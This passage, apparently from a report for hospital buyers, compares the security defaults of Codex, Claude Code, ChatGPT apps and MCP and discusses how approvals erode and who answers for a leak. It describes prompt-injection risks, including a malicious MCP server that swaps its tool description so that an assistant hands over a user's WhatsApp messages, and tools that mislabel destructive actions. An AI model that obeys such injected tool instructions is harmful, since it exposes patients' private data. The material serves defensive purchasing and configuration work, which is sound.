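ChatGPT is closer to what a hospital might buy, because its apps can connect it to mailboxes and documents. Business workspaces start with apps and plugins enabled, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, but someone still has to connect an account before an app can reach that account's data. New Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set of apps on. OpenAI exempts Healthcare workspaces from those defaults, according to *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, so a hospital should check which apps are enabled on the first day.

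Many of these products connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its software kits passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that a person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a tool call, which, as in ETSI's standard, is only a recommendation. The July version of MCP tightened the rules for authorisation, but IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, describes authorisation as still optional.

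| | Protected as delivered | No extra charge | Weakening is deliberate and informed | Fails by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes: network off, changes confined to one project | Yes, though optional automatic review adds to usage | Mostly: the riskiest option has "danger" in its name, but also the shortcut "yolo" | Yes: if an automatic review fails or times out, the action doesn't run |
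| Claude Code (Pro, Max, Team) | Partly: a classifier checks actions, but firm limits on what they can reach are optional | Yes, since August 2026 | Partly: skipping all checks takes a flag containing "dangerously", but "don't ask again" is one click | Partly: after repeated blocks it asks a person |
| ChatGPT Business apps | Partly: apps on, accounts not yet connected | Partly: access by job role needs an Enterprise or Edu workspace | Partly: one click on an approval card can also allow later actions | Partly: riskier actions may need confirmation or meet a refusal |
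| MCP | No: authorisation and human approval are optional | Not applicable | Partly: one-click installation of a local tool server requires consent, but its tools may change later | Partly: servers must reject credentials issued for another service |

Codex scores best, partly because a coding agent can do useful work offline in one folder, while an email assistant needs a connection to the outside world. MCP's low score is also a little unfair, because customers don't switch on a protocol, which is a set of rules for products. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) makes the products responsible for security by default, which has to come from careful implementation.

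One of Codex's better defaults is to always ask for approval when a connected tool labels an action as destructive. But the tool's developer writes that label, and a malicious developer could label a destructive action as harmless. MCP's rules require products to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

A buyer can also learn from how a developer configures its own product. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI sets up Codex for its staff. The company loosens the setting that blocks all network access, allowing Codex to reach a list of expected destinations and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. It also removes the option to run Codex without its sandbox. A hospital could similarly allow its assistant to reach a few named destinations and prevent any single member of staff from switching off the rest of the protection.

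### How defaults wear away

Secure defaults tend to erode through small decisions that each seem reasonable. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent of users allowed any command. Another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. These users were mostly trying to avoid interruptions, and busy clinic staff would have the same motive. The hospital can track this erosion by counting "always allow" rules each month, and limit it by giving each rule an expiry date.

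Setup guides spread weaker settings from one customer to the next. Fyxer, which sells an email assistant, explains in *How to enable apps and MCP connectors in ChatGPT* that its app may show as disabled because Enterprise and Edu workspaces keep apps off by default. It then tells administrators to enable access for the organisation. The instructions are legitimate and the administrator acts deliberately, but Fyxer wants the connection made. Such guides also go out of date. According to OpenAI's current pages, new Enterprise workspaces start with some apps already on. If a setting matches a supplier's guide exactly and nobody at the organisation can explain it, someone probably copied it.

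A new connector can make a hospital's earlier safe decision unsafe. An assistant that reads appointments is fairly safe until someone adds a tool that posts to an outside calendar. A connected tool can also change after approval, because MCP lets a server alter its list of tools and only recommends that the server notify the products using it. NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server gave a harmless description of its tool when the user installed it, then switched after the tool's second use to instructions that made the assistant hand over the user's WhatsApp messages. The hospital can store a copy of each tool's description and block the tool when the description changes. NSA also recommends scanning the network regularly for MCP servers that nobody approved.

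A model update can make a configuration less secure even if every setting stays the same. The new version may follow a hidden instruction that the old one ignored, or use tools in an order nobody tested. Suppliers can also change the defaults. When Anthropic switched Claude Code to automatic checks, the change affected only organisations whose administrators had not set a default. Important settings are therefore worth specifying even when they match the current default.

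Faults on the supplier's side can have a similar effect. A fault at OpenAI once switched off write actions for some ChatGPT connectors, and the company told administrators they could re-enable them by hand. Losing write actions was a safe way to fail, but an administrator facing many complaints might turn on all of them, including some that were off before the fault. Comparing the settings from before and after an outage would show this.

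Erosion also affects the people who approve actions. If they approve nearly every request in less time than it takes to read it, the approval step provides little protection. The hospital could adapt Anthropic's experiment by slipping a fake request into the queue each month, such as one to send a fictional patient's results to an unknown address. The share of staff who refuse it is a better measure of whether approval works than the overall approval rate.

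### Who answers for a setting

Suppose the test results leak. The hospital gave the assistant an account with too much access, the supplier shipped it with approval turned off, and the host kept no useful log. Each can correctly say that the other two could have prevented it.

Cloud companies usually divide security into protections the customer inherits and controls the customer must configure. Curry and Chuvakin (2025) describe Google's version of this shared responsibility in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*. The division is reasonable when the supplier secures the data centre and the customer manages the list of users. It is less helpful for defaults, which the supplier chooses and the customer can change. Official advice from ASD's ACSC also leaves the division unclear, because it addresses its recommendations on secure defaults to both vendors and operators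 without assigning them to either.

A fairer rule follows from the third part of the test for secure defaults. Whoever chose a setting is responsible for it until someone who has been told the risk changes it, and then that person is responsible. If the supplier shipped the assistant with approval off, the supplier is responsible for step 3 of the attack. If the supplier shipped it with approval on and a hospital manager turned approval off after reading the warning, the hospital is responsible. The supplier still carries much of the blame if the manager saw only a box labelled "Enable smart replies", or if the product was so awkward with approval on that nearly every customer turned it off.

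The rule needs an addition for anything the customer brings in. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* makes the customer responsible for checking that such a server is safe. That is fair for a server the hospital wrote, but harder to defend for a third party's server, whose tools can change after the hospital has checked them. For some agents in ChatGPT, the employee who builds the agent also decides when users must approve its actions, so a receptionist with no security training could choose one of the hospital's most important settings.

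Responsibility for one control may be split among several people. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, separate settings govern who may use an app, which outside account it reaches, which actions it can take and when it asks first. Blocking an app's actions doesn't necessarily block information that ChatGPT has already synced from it, according to the same guidance. An administrator might switch off mailbox searches after an incident but leave copies of the emails available to ChatGPT.

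Patients shouldn't have to sort any of this out. They gave their data to the hospital, so the hospital should answer to them first and then recover what it can from its suppliers. The 2024 case Moffatt v. Air Canada, which Metere cites, gives some legal support for that order. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. But that was a small claim about a mistaken answer, with no attacker involved, so it is only a limited guide to how a court would treat a leak.

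The hospital can settle most of these questions before signing by attaching the configuration table to the contract, naming one owner for each row and requiring notice before any change. Logging needs particular care because the host records calls to the model, the supplier records tool use and the hospital records who opened which file. Unless all three use the same reference number for a given email, an investigator may be unable to trace it from the inbox to the leak.
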